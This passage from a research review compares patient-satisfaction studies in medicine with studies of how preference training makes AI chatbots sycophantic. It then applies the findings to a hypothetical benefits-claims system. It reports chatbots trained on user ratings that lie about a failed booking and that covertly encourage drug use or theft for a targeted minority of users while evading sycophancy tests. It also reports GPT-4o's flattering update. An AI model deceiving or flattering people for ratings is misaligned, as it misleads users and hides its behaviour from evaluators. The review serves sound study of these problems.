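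Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors agree to requests for tests and drugs of little use, which pleases patients but sometimes harms them. Another possible explanation is that very ill people depend on their doctors more and appreciate them more, but the most satisfied patients reported better health on average. Their extra risk of death also rose, to 44%, when the researchers left out patients with poor health and at least three chronic diseases.

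However, the survey didn't record whether patients had asked for anything or whether their treatment was necessary. On four of the five satisfaction questions, patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. On the fifth, they rated their care overall. A patient whose doctor had refused a request could still give top marks on all five. The study therefore links good reports about doctors with later deaths, but the idea that unnecessary treatment explains the link is a guess.

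Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, listed several ways the study's methods could have produced its results. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalyzed the same survey, separating deaths that good medical care can often prevent from deaths that it can't. Satisfaction was significantly associated with the unpreventable deaths but not with the preventable ones. If satisfied patients were dying because of their medical care, the opposite pattern would seem more likely. This isn't conclusive, because there were fewer preventable deaths, which makes an effect harder to detect, and a fatal complication of needless surgery might not count as preventable.

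Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of respondents were in a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking a year later, so one year's answers are an unreliable measure of several years of care. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient had a significant association with mortality, and doctors may well spend more time with people who are close to death.

Other researchers have since found the same association between satisfaction and mortality, so it probably isn't a fluke. The dispute is about its cause.

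### Doctors who give more unnecessary care

A better test would measure treatment and satisfaction in different people. Someone who values medicine highly may visit more often, receive more tests and give higher ratings, even if ordering more tests does not raise a doctor's ratings. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) therefore used two separate samples in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. They used the insurance claims of a fifth of patients in traditional Medicare to estimate how often the patients of 100,743 primary care practitioners received eight services of little value. These included prostate cancer tests for men aged 75 and over and early scans for ordinary back pain. The ratings came from a survey sample 1.5% as large, so very few people were in both.

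The researchers divided the practitioners into ten groups by how much low-value care their patients received. Patients rated their health care 9.13 out of 10 in the group with the most low-value care and 9.16 in the group with the least. No measure except waiting times differed by more than 0.06 points between any two groups. Scores for waiting times were 0.45 points lower in the group with the most low-value care. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that overwhelmed practices may order wasteful services instead of providing care that takes more time and thought.

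This is good evidence that doctors don't have to overtreat people to be liked. It is weaker evidence that doctors can refuse requests without being liked less, because insurance claims show what patients received but not what they asked for. Patients may also choose doctors whose habits suit them, so a doctor who orders few tests may attract people who don't want many.

Averages can also hide a real effect. Suppose one patient in 20 asks for a useless scan, and a refusal lowers that patient's rating by one point. A doctor who refuses every such request will average only 0.05 points less than a doctor who always agrees. That difference is about as large as the biggest gaps in the study, excluding those for waiting times.

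Reviews of the wider research also find little sign of a general conflict between satisfaction and quality. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reports that better patient experiences are associated with closer adherence to recommended treatment, better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2015) adds that the vast majority of studies in that review found either a positive link or none. These researchers are not neutral about the federal patient surveys, because they helped develop them with government funding.

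Some evidence on spending also conflicts with Fenton's. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that Tsai and colleagues found Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient for major surgery and the following month of care at hospitals with higher patient ratings. Much of the saving came from fewer readmissions and less care after discharge.

These findings are compatible with outcome-induced bias. A well-run hospital may have both good ratings and good results because its staff explain things clearly, prevent infections and make sensible decisions. But a patient whose doctor there correctly refuses to prescribe an opioid may still rate the hospital lower than a patient who gets one.

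### What a refusal costs

Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of refusals more directly in *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*. They studied 1,319 visits to family doctors at one medical center in northern California. Patients requested something in about two-thirds of visits, and doctors granted about 85% of the requests. The researchers ranked visits by the patient's satisfaction with the doctor, from the 1st percentile to the 100th. For each type of request, they compared the rankings of visits where the doctor refused with those where the doctor agreed.

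| Request | Average fall in satisfaction after a refusal |
|---|---|
| New medication other than a painkiller or antibiotic | 20 percentile points |
| Referral | 20 |
| Pain medication | 11 |
| Laboratory test | 9 |
| Antibiotic, radiology test or other test | No clear fall |

A fall of 20 points would take a doctor from the middle of a ranking to the 30th percentile. The difference in ratings may be smaller than this suggests, because most patients give high ratings and a small difference in score can move a visit a long way down the list. Doctors also didn't refuse requests at random, and some refusals probably happened in visits that were already going badly.

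The result for antibiotics is surprising, since doctors often say they are what patients get upset about. One possible reason is that doctors have had years of practice explaining why a cold doesn't need them. But antibiotics were the rarest request, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

### Wanting an antibiotic and not getting one

Other studies of antibiotics disagree less than they seem to. Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues surveyed 432 American veterans who had visited a clinic with a cold or similar infection (*Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, 2022). On a scale from 18 to 90, average satisfaction was 67.7 among those who got an antibiotic and 66.9 among those who didn't.

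Those averages combine veterans who wanted antibiotics with veterans who didn't. Among veterans who got none and remembered this correctly, those who expected antibiotics for such infections scored 16.6 points lower than those who didn't, nearly a quarter of the scale. This group had only 32 veterans, some of whom gave no clear answer about their expectations, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The gap may also partly reflect the kind of person who expects antibiotics, because veterans who expected them tended to be less satisfied even when they got them.

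Memory was another problem. The survey went out up to two and a half years after the visit, and just over half of the veterans who recalled getting no antibiotic had received one.

Coenen, Francis and colleagues (2013), in *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, analyzed more and fresher answers, from 2,690 adults in 13 European countries who saw a doctor or nurse about a cough and then filled in a diary. Separate questions covered whether patients had expected, hoped for or asked for antibiotics. A quarter of those who expected antibiotics were not hoping for them.

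About 93% of patients were satisfied with the visit. Only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them. Their odds of being satisfied were 0.39 times those of patients who had hoped for antibiotics and got them. If 95% of patients who get the antibiotics they hoped for are satisfied, that ratio means about 88% of those who don't get them are satisfied.

The diaries also allowed a rough check on whether patients who wanted antibiotics needed them more. These patients were no sicker at the first visit than others, and they recovered at about the same speed with or without the drugs. On average, then, their lower satisfaction was a sign that they had not received what they wanted, not that doctors had been wrong to refuse them.

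Clinicians were bad at telling which patients wanted antibiotics. The odds of a prescription were 12 times as high when the clinician thought the patient wanted antibiotics, but only about two and a half times as high when the patient actually hoped for them. Clinicians also failed to notice most dissatisfaction. Of the 123 patients who did not say they were satisfied, clinicians thought 108 were satisfied. A clinician who prescribes to please patients therefore often misjudges what they want and whether the prescription pleased them.

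Doctors may mainly remember the arguments with patients over refused antibiotics. *Between Patient Pressure and Professional Responsibility* (Horváth, Szepesi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 181 general practitioners in Hungary. About 64% said patients express dissatisfaction when they don't get antibiotics, and 71% had had at least one conflict over a refusal in the previous six months. Although 87% said they don't give in to pressure, 36% admitted prescribing antibiotics "just in case" during those months.

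People can also be more satisfied after getting an antibiotic without having wanted one. *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center* (Zhang, Bodinayake and colleagues, 2021) found somewhat higher satisfaction among patients who received antibiotics at a public hospital in Sri Lanka. But only 22% of these patients knew they had received one, and hardly anyone had come expecting one. They may have liked leaving with medicine, which was the most common reason satisfied patients gave for their satisfaction. Or doctors may have prescribed antibiotics for illnesses whose sufferers are easier to please.

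### Two questions about the same visit

How dissatisfied patients seem after a refusal depends on what the survey asks. Courtenay, Rowbotham and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotics for acute respiratory tract infections*, surveyed 120 patients in England, Scotland and Wales who had seen a prescribing nurse or pharmacist. The patients rated both the proposed treatment and the consultation as a whole.

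| Patients | Satisfied with the treatment | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|
| Expected an antibiotic and got one (23) | 100% | 100% |
| Expected an antibiotic and got none (27) | 59% | 89% |
| Did not expect an antibiotic and got one (16) | 100% | 100% |
| Did not expect an antibiotic and got none (49) | 94% | 100% |

Among the 27 patients who didn't get the antibiotic they expected, the result differs by 30 percentage points depending on the question. The differences in satisfaction with treatment are too large to be due to chance. The differences in overall satisfaction could be due to chance, given the small groups and the number of comparisons, but 27 patients are too few to show that a refusal had no effect. The prescribers recruited the patients and may have avoided inviting unhappy ones.

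A question about the treatment comes close to asking whether patients got what they wanted. The overall question lets them weigh that against the rest of the visit, and these visits were unusually good. Patients described long appointments, thorough examinations and clear explanations. One prescriber admitted to examining patients who didn't need it, to reassure them. Patients who were refused what they wanted can therefore still give a high overall score because of a good explanation or a reassuring examination, whether or not the refusal was correct.

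Whoever writes the survey can make refusals look harmless or infuriating. From the same 27 refused patients, a clinic could report that 89% were satisfied and a critic could report that 41% were not.

Defenders of the federal surveys reply that most of the questions are about specific experiences, such as whether the doctor listened carefully, rather than overall satisfaction, which Anhang Price and colleagues call "highly subjective." But Jerant's group built its satisfaction score from questions about specific experiences, and refusals still lowered it. A patient who asked for a drug and didn't get it may decide that the doctor wasn't listening, much as the conference authors gave critical reviewers low marks for understanding. Disappointment is less likely to affect the answer to "Did the doctor tell you why?"

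### The pain questions on the hospital survey

The best-known dispute over wording concerns HCAHPS, the survey that American hospitals give to a sample of recently discharged patients. Anhang Price and colleagues note that its results made up 30% of the score Medicare used to adjust hospital payments in fiscal year 2014. At that time, the survey included questions for patients who had needed pain medicine about how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. As deaths from opioids rose, many doctors complained that these questions gave hospitals a reason to prescribe opioids too freely.

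Some evidence suggests that opioids raise ratings. In the California study, refusing pain medication lowered satisfaction by 11 percentile points. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* (Donaldson, Heyming and colleagues, 2021) examined 15,895 visits to a children's emergency department, where parents answered a question much like the second one on the hospital survey. Of the parents whose children received an opioid, 71.6% said that staff "definitely" did everything they could to help with the child's discomfort, compared with 65.5% of other parents. After adjustment for pain, diagnosis and other factors, parents were also more likely to give the department a 9 or 10 out of 10 if the child had received an opioid, but not if the child had received another painkiller.

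Parents of older teenagers were an important exception, as they gave worse ratings when their child received an opioid for mild pain. The model predicted that 84% of parents of 17-year-olds in that situation would give a 9 or 10, compared with 92% if the pain was severe. Donaldson and colleagues think these parents saw the drug as an unnecessary risk at an age when some teenagers start misusing drugs.

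If so, these parents gave lower ratings to something close to a wrongful grant because they could recognize it. They could see how much pain the child was in, and they had heard a great deal about opioids. Few patients know as much about the harm from a needless scan or antibiotic. The study covers only one hospital and only drugs that staff gave during the visit, not take-home prescriptions.

Whether the payment rules led hospitals to prescribe more opioids is a separate question. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, so such incentives may affect treatment. But in 2015 Anhang Price and colleagues knew of no published evidence that providers got higher scores on the federal surveys by giving inappropriate care. Doctors might still have prescribed opioids because they believed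 it would help their scores. The cough study shows that doctors can respond strongly to what they think patients want, even when they are mistaken.

Medicare stopped counting the pain questions toward payment from fiscal year 2018, although it said it knew of no study connecting them to opioid prescribing. In January 2018 it replaced them with questions about whether staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. Congress restricted pain questions in an opioid law that October, and Medicare dropped the new ones a year later. The survey introduced in January 2025 has 32 questions, including new ones on rest and on how well staff worked together, but none on pain.

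The 2018 wording was arguably the best of these versions. A hospital that refused an opioid could score well on it by discussing the pain and offering something else, while the older wording made it hard to score well if the patient was still in pain. Removing the questions entirely had a drawback, because some hospitals undertreat pain and only patients know how much they hurt.

### Adjusting for who the patients are

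Medicare adjusts HCAHPS scores before comparing hospitals, because some people give higher ratings than others for the same care. Older patients tend to report better experiences. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* reports that, in a national sample of 10,157 adults, people in better physical and mental health were also more satisfied. This *patient-mix adjustment* estimates the score each hospital would have received if all hospitals had treated the same mix of patients.

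Suppose that, for identical care, patients over 65 give an average rating of 9 and younger patients give 8. Hospital P's patients are 80% over 65 and Hospital Q's are 40%, so their raw averages are 8.8 and 8.4. If the ratings are adjusted to a standard mix of 60% over 65, both hospitals score 8.6. The adjustment also gives hospitals less reason to avoid patients who tend to give low ratings.

The same arithmetic could adjust for whether a hospital granted patients' requests. Suppose patients give a 9 when they get what they asked for and an 8 when they don't, and that P grants 80% of requests while Q grants 40%. Again, the raw scores are 8.8 and 8.4, and the adjusted scores are equal. The adjustment removes an unfair penalty if Q refused only opioids that patients didn't need, but it hides bad care if Q refused pain relief to people recovering from surgery.

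The main reason to leave requests out is that the hospital decides which ones to grant, and those decisions are part of the care the survey is meant to evaluate. A patient's age, by contrast, isn't a decision the hospital makes about treatment. The survey also doesn't record what patients asked for. Even if it did, somebody would have to check which refusals were right, and any statistical correction for outcomes has the same problem.

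### When correct care disappoints

Satisfaction and correct care conflict most clearly when a patient wants something specific that wouldn't help, can't see why it wouldn't, and gets nothing in its place. The conflict is smaller when any of these three factors is missing. Patients who weren't hoping for antibiotics didn't mind going without them, and parents who understood the risk of opioids disliked getting them for mild pain. Anhang Price and colleagues list ways for doctors to refuse a request without losing a patient's goodwill, such as asking about the reason for it, proposing an alternative, or offering to reconsider if the patient's condition changes.

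An office that decides benefit claims has fewer of these options. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold can recommend cough medicine and a follow-up visit, and the cold usually goes away, which makes the refusal look wise. When the office refuses someone housing benefit, it has no substitute to offer, and the claimant still owes the rent.

Refusals are also much more common in claims than in medical care. If each refusal lowers a rating by a full point, a doctor who refuses one patient in 20 loses 0.05 points on average, which few people would notice. System A in the worked example denies 420 of its 1,000 claims, so it would lose 0.42 points.

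## What happens when a model is trained to please its raters

Preference training adjusts a model to produce more of what people rate highly. It can act on rating differences as small as the 0.05 points that a doctor might lose for refusing needless scans, even if nobody at the organization notices them. Nearly all the evidence about its effects comes from chatbots, where the closest thing to a wrongful grant is sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or praising a plan that deserves criticism.

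### How preference training works

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. Preference training comes after that, and usually goes like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
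2. A person says which answer is better.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the first model directly on the choices. Others replace the choices in step 2 with ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up.

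The scores in step 3 usually follow a simple rule. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, then

score of answer 1 − score of answer 2 = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An even split gives a score difference of 0, and a split of 73% to 27% gives a difference of 1. The rule doesn't depend on why people chose as they did. If they like answers that agree with them, agreement raises an answer's score just as accuracy does.

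This preference enters the reward model through comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when it leads the reward model to score agreeing answers higher. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) If the rule above fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) over these pairs is positive, where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair.

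A reward model can favor correction even when agreement wins most of the votes. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer correction by 99% to 1% in the tenth, perhaps because the mistake is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09, so the reward model slightly favors correction.

Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias toward agreement is therefore strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Affected people are always in a similar position, since they rate decisions on their own claims.

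### When training increases agreement

The main theorem in the paper concerns step 4. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(*βr*). Here *r* is the answer's score, *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high scores, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. It follows that, for any prompt,

change in share of agreeing answers = covariance(agreement, exp(*βr*)) / average of exp(*βr*)

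where agreement is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance and the average both apply to the answers of the starting model. Training therefore increases agreement when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(*βr*) than its corrections.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Agreeing answers score *r* = 1 and corrections score *r* = 0, so 73% of raters prefer agreement. If *β* is 1, then exp(*βr*) is 2.718 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, with an average of 0.2 × 2.718 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.344. The covariance of *r* and exp(*βr*) is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.718 − 1) = 0.275. Dividing 0.275 by 1.344 gives a rise of about 20 percentage points, so the trained model agrees about 40% of the time.

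The multiplication 0.2 × 0.8 shows that the starting model matters as well as the scores. With the same scores and the same *β*, a model that is nearly settled either way changes much less:

| Share of agreeing answers before training | After training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | +3 |
| 20% | 40% | +20 |
| 50% | 73% | +23 |
| 90% | 96% | +6 |

When training is weak, exp(*βr*) is close to 1 + *βr*, so whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score. Stronger training gives more weight to answers with very high scores, which can reverse the direction. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 3. Corrections have the higher average (0.5 against 0.3), so training with a *β* of 0.1 reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With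 a *β* of 1, agreement rises to 31%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or did only a short trial run, would miss this increase.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the scores favored agreement and less common on the others.

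Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The size of the penalty is

(1 / *β*) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(*βr*) for agreeing and correcting answers, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the first example this is ln(2.718 / 1) = 1, which cancels the whole advantage of agreeing, and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while preventing a rise in sycophancy. They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

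The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so whoever applies it has to know when that is. A claims office can easily tell whether its system granted a claim, but it would also have to know which claims were invalid. If the office penalized every grant, the system would refuse more valid claims too.

### What users reward

Whether preference training favors sycophancy depends on what raters like. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 chatbots, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the chatbots did so 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with them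 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how people react to being affirmed. In two, participants imagined being the writer in one of four such disputes and read an AI-written reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the writer's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their behavior. The table gives the effect of affirmation in points on a seven-point scale.

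| What participants reported | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined disputes resembled claimants with invalid claims, because outsiders had already judged the behavior to be wrong. They still gave higher ratings to the reply that took their side, as the worked example predicts for people who care more about a favorable outcome than about correctness. Participants also often called the affirming chatbots "objective" or "fair", so many seem not to have recognized the flattery.

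These experiments partly fill a gap that Batzner, Stocker and colleagues pointed out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025). They identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, and none of the studies they reviewed had measured how people perceive it.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. A reply that corrected people tactfully might lose less than half a point, or nothing. People also rated only a single reply or conversation, so the ratings don't show whether people get tired of flattery.

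### Training on users' own reactions

The raters in step 2 are often paid workers who have no stake in the answer. Training on users' own reactions is closer to training a claims system on claimants' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

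In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book travel with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies, but the chatbot began nudging people to give up on the trip.

In another setting, some simulated users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or theft and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy did not change. Averages over all users could likewise hide a claims system's bad treatment of one group of claimants.

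Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users so that harmful behavior could win good ratings. Their experiments show what can happen when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how often real people give it.

A real case followed six months later, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

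OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things, so nobody can say how much the ratings alone contributed.

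User approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company went with the users. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Because user approval had already helped shape the model, the trial was unlikely to reveal that users were rewarding the wrong thing. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over concerns like the testers', even when user trials look good.

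A later experiment at Meta isolated the effect of users' reactions much better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users would add a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, to a message from Meta's chatbot. They made two new versions of the chatbot by adding this reward, at two weights, to their usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to the original chatbot or one of the new versions.

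| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to send a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes repeated it, even when the user had not finished. Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. These changes were far milder than those Williams and colleagues saw, perhaps because training kept the other rewards and few real users asked for encouragement to steal.

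The reward model predicted reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a Love reaction when the chatbot refuses their request. These refusals are the closest equivalent in this research to correctly denying a claim. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward, which was based on expert annotators' judgments, to offset the bias.

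### Evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic just before it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this with three small models whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers ran three tests on each copy. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training.

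| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user when giving personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four, and made no difference in one. The largest later increase came from a further training stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. So sycophancy can also rise when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

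Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model that goes with agreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. The supervised fine-tuning examples produced it about as strongly as the preference data did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. Within the preference data, the answers marked as better produced it more strongly, on average, than the rejected ones. So the preference data did favor sycophancy, but had much less effect than the usual account suggests.

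Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. The team tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the question included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pre-trained moved toward B. But when a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their answer, while every later version gave in more often.

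Models already gave in often after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made this less common in one model family and more common in another. Yao and colleagues also found that later training made models hold their answers more firmly when nobody challenged them, so a single suggestion changed fewer answers even though it pushed them just as hard. A test that counts changed answers can therefore make a model look more independent than it is.

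Raters' choices provide a different kind of counter-evidence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of these choices. For each collection, they subtracted the percentage of pairs in which the less agreeable answer was preferred from the percentage in which the more agreeable one was. An AI judge also assessed whether the user's claim was valid.

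| Collection | Who chose | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and they are often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. They didn't train a model on these choices, so their audit can't show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

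The last column matters most for decisions on claims, because it covers cases where the user should have heard "no". Among real users the gap there was 23.4 points, by far the largest in the table. Among crowdworkers playing a user it was 3.4, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This roughly fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. The three collections also differ in their instructions, topics and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

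Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions based on 20 values they thought likely to favor agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. One set of instructions rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." Small models trained under the 20 sets agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained under instructions that played down the same values. When the values were chosen at random, emphasizing them sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

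### How the findings fit the theorem

These results are all consistent with the theorem, which describes how training changes a model's level of agreement, not where its starting level came from. SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. In the earlier table, a push that moves a model from 50% to 73% moves one at 90% only to 96%.

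The theorem also doesn't predict that agreement will rise on every prompt. Reward models favored it on only 30–40% of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. Increases on some prompts and decreases on others can largely cancel out in a test's average, which would look like the mix of small rises and falls in Yang and colleagues' results.

Weak preferences can still have large effects if training optimizes for them strongly enough. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%. If those percentages carry over directly to the scores, agreeing raises an answer's score by ln(28.4 / 19.8) = 0.36 points. A model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time would then agree 26% of the time with a *β* of 1, but 60% of the time with a *β* of 5. Real training also rewards many other qualities, some of which conflict with agreement, so this calculation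 shows only that a small gap in the data doesn't guarantee a small effect.

The stages of training are also hard to separate, because chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found in that text may therefore come from earlier raters. In a preliminary check, they found a collection of human preferences less sycophantic than the data used for either stage, which doesn't support this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

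Yang and colleagues therefore have a good case that raters are not the main source of sycophancy in the models they tested. But for an organization that already has a working model, it is more useful to know what will happen if it adds a reward based on ratings from the people the model serves, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. The Meta experiment shows that even a modest weight on users' reactions changes a chatbot's behavior, and the GPT-4o update suggests that the change can be bad enough for a company to withdraw the product.

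### From chatbots to claims

The theorem covers any behavior, so it also applies to granting invalid claims. Suppose System A from the worked example would grant any valid claim with a probability of 90% and any invalid one with a probability of 10%. The office now trains it to raise claimants' ratings. A grant earns 2.5 points more than a denial if the claim is valid, and 1.5 points more if it isn't. The expected results for 1,000 claims are as follows:

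| Strength of training (*β*) | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | Correct decisions | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60 | 40 | 900 | 3.61 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 59 | 911 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 5 | 133 | 862 | 3.89 |
| 3 | 0 | 364 | 636 | 4.25 |

A little training makes the system more accurate, because people with valid claims react more strongly to a denial, and the system quickly learns not to deny them. With more training, wrongful grants outnumber the wrongful denials avoided, so accuracy falls while ratings keep rising. An office that checked accuracy only after a short trial would see both accuracy and ratings improve and might conclude that it should keep training.

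In this calculation, training has no effect on cases the system is already certain about. That may be too optimistic, because real training adjusts the same parameters for all cases, so a tendency to grant doubtful claims could spread to clear ones.

A chatbot user who wants agreement may still give a good rating to a correction if it is warm and admits that the question is confusing. A warm refusal letter still leaves a claimant without the benefit they applied for. Ratings therefore probably differ more between approved and refused claims than between chatbot answers that agree and those that don't, which would make training on claimants' ratings more dangerous.

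On the other hand, compliments alone won't satisfy a claimant, so a claims system has fewer easy ways to win a good rating, though it might still find some. If the survey arrives before the payment is due, falsely promising that the money is on its way could work as well as the false booking did, at least until the claimant checks a bank account. Grants also cost the office money, whereas flattery doesn't show up in a chatbot company's accounts. A benefits office whose spending rose by a third would probably ask why.

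A claimant also sees only one decision, so the office can't ask them to choose between a grant and a denial of the same claim. It would have to train its reward model on single ratings, as Meta did, and compare people who won with different people who lost. It may also get few ratings, since only about one in a thousand of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The claimants who do rate a decision may be unusual in ways that affect what the system learns.

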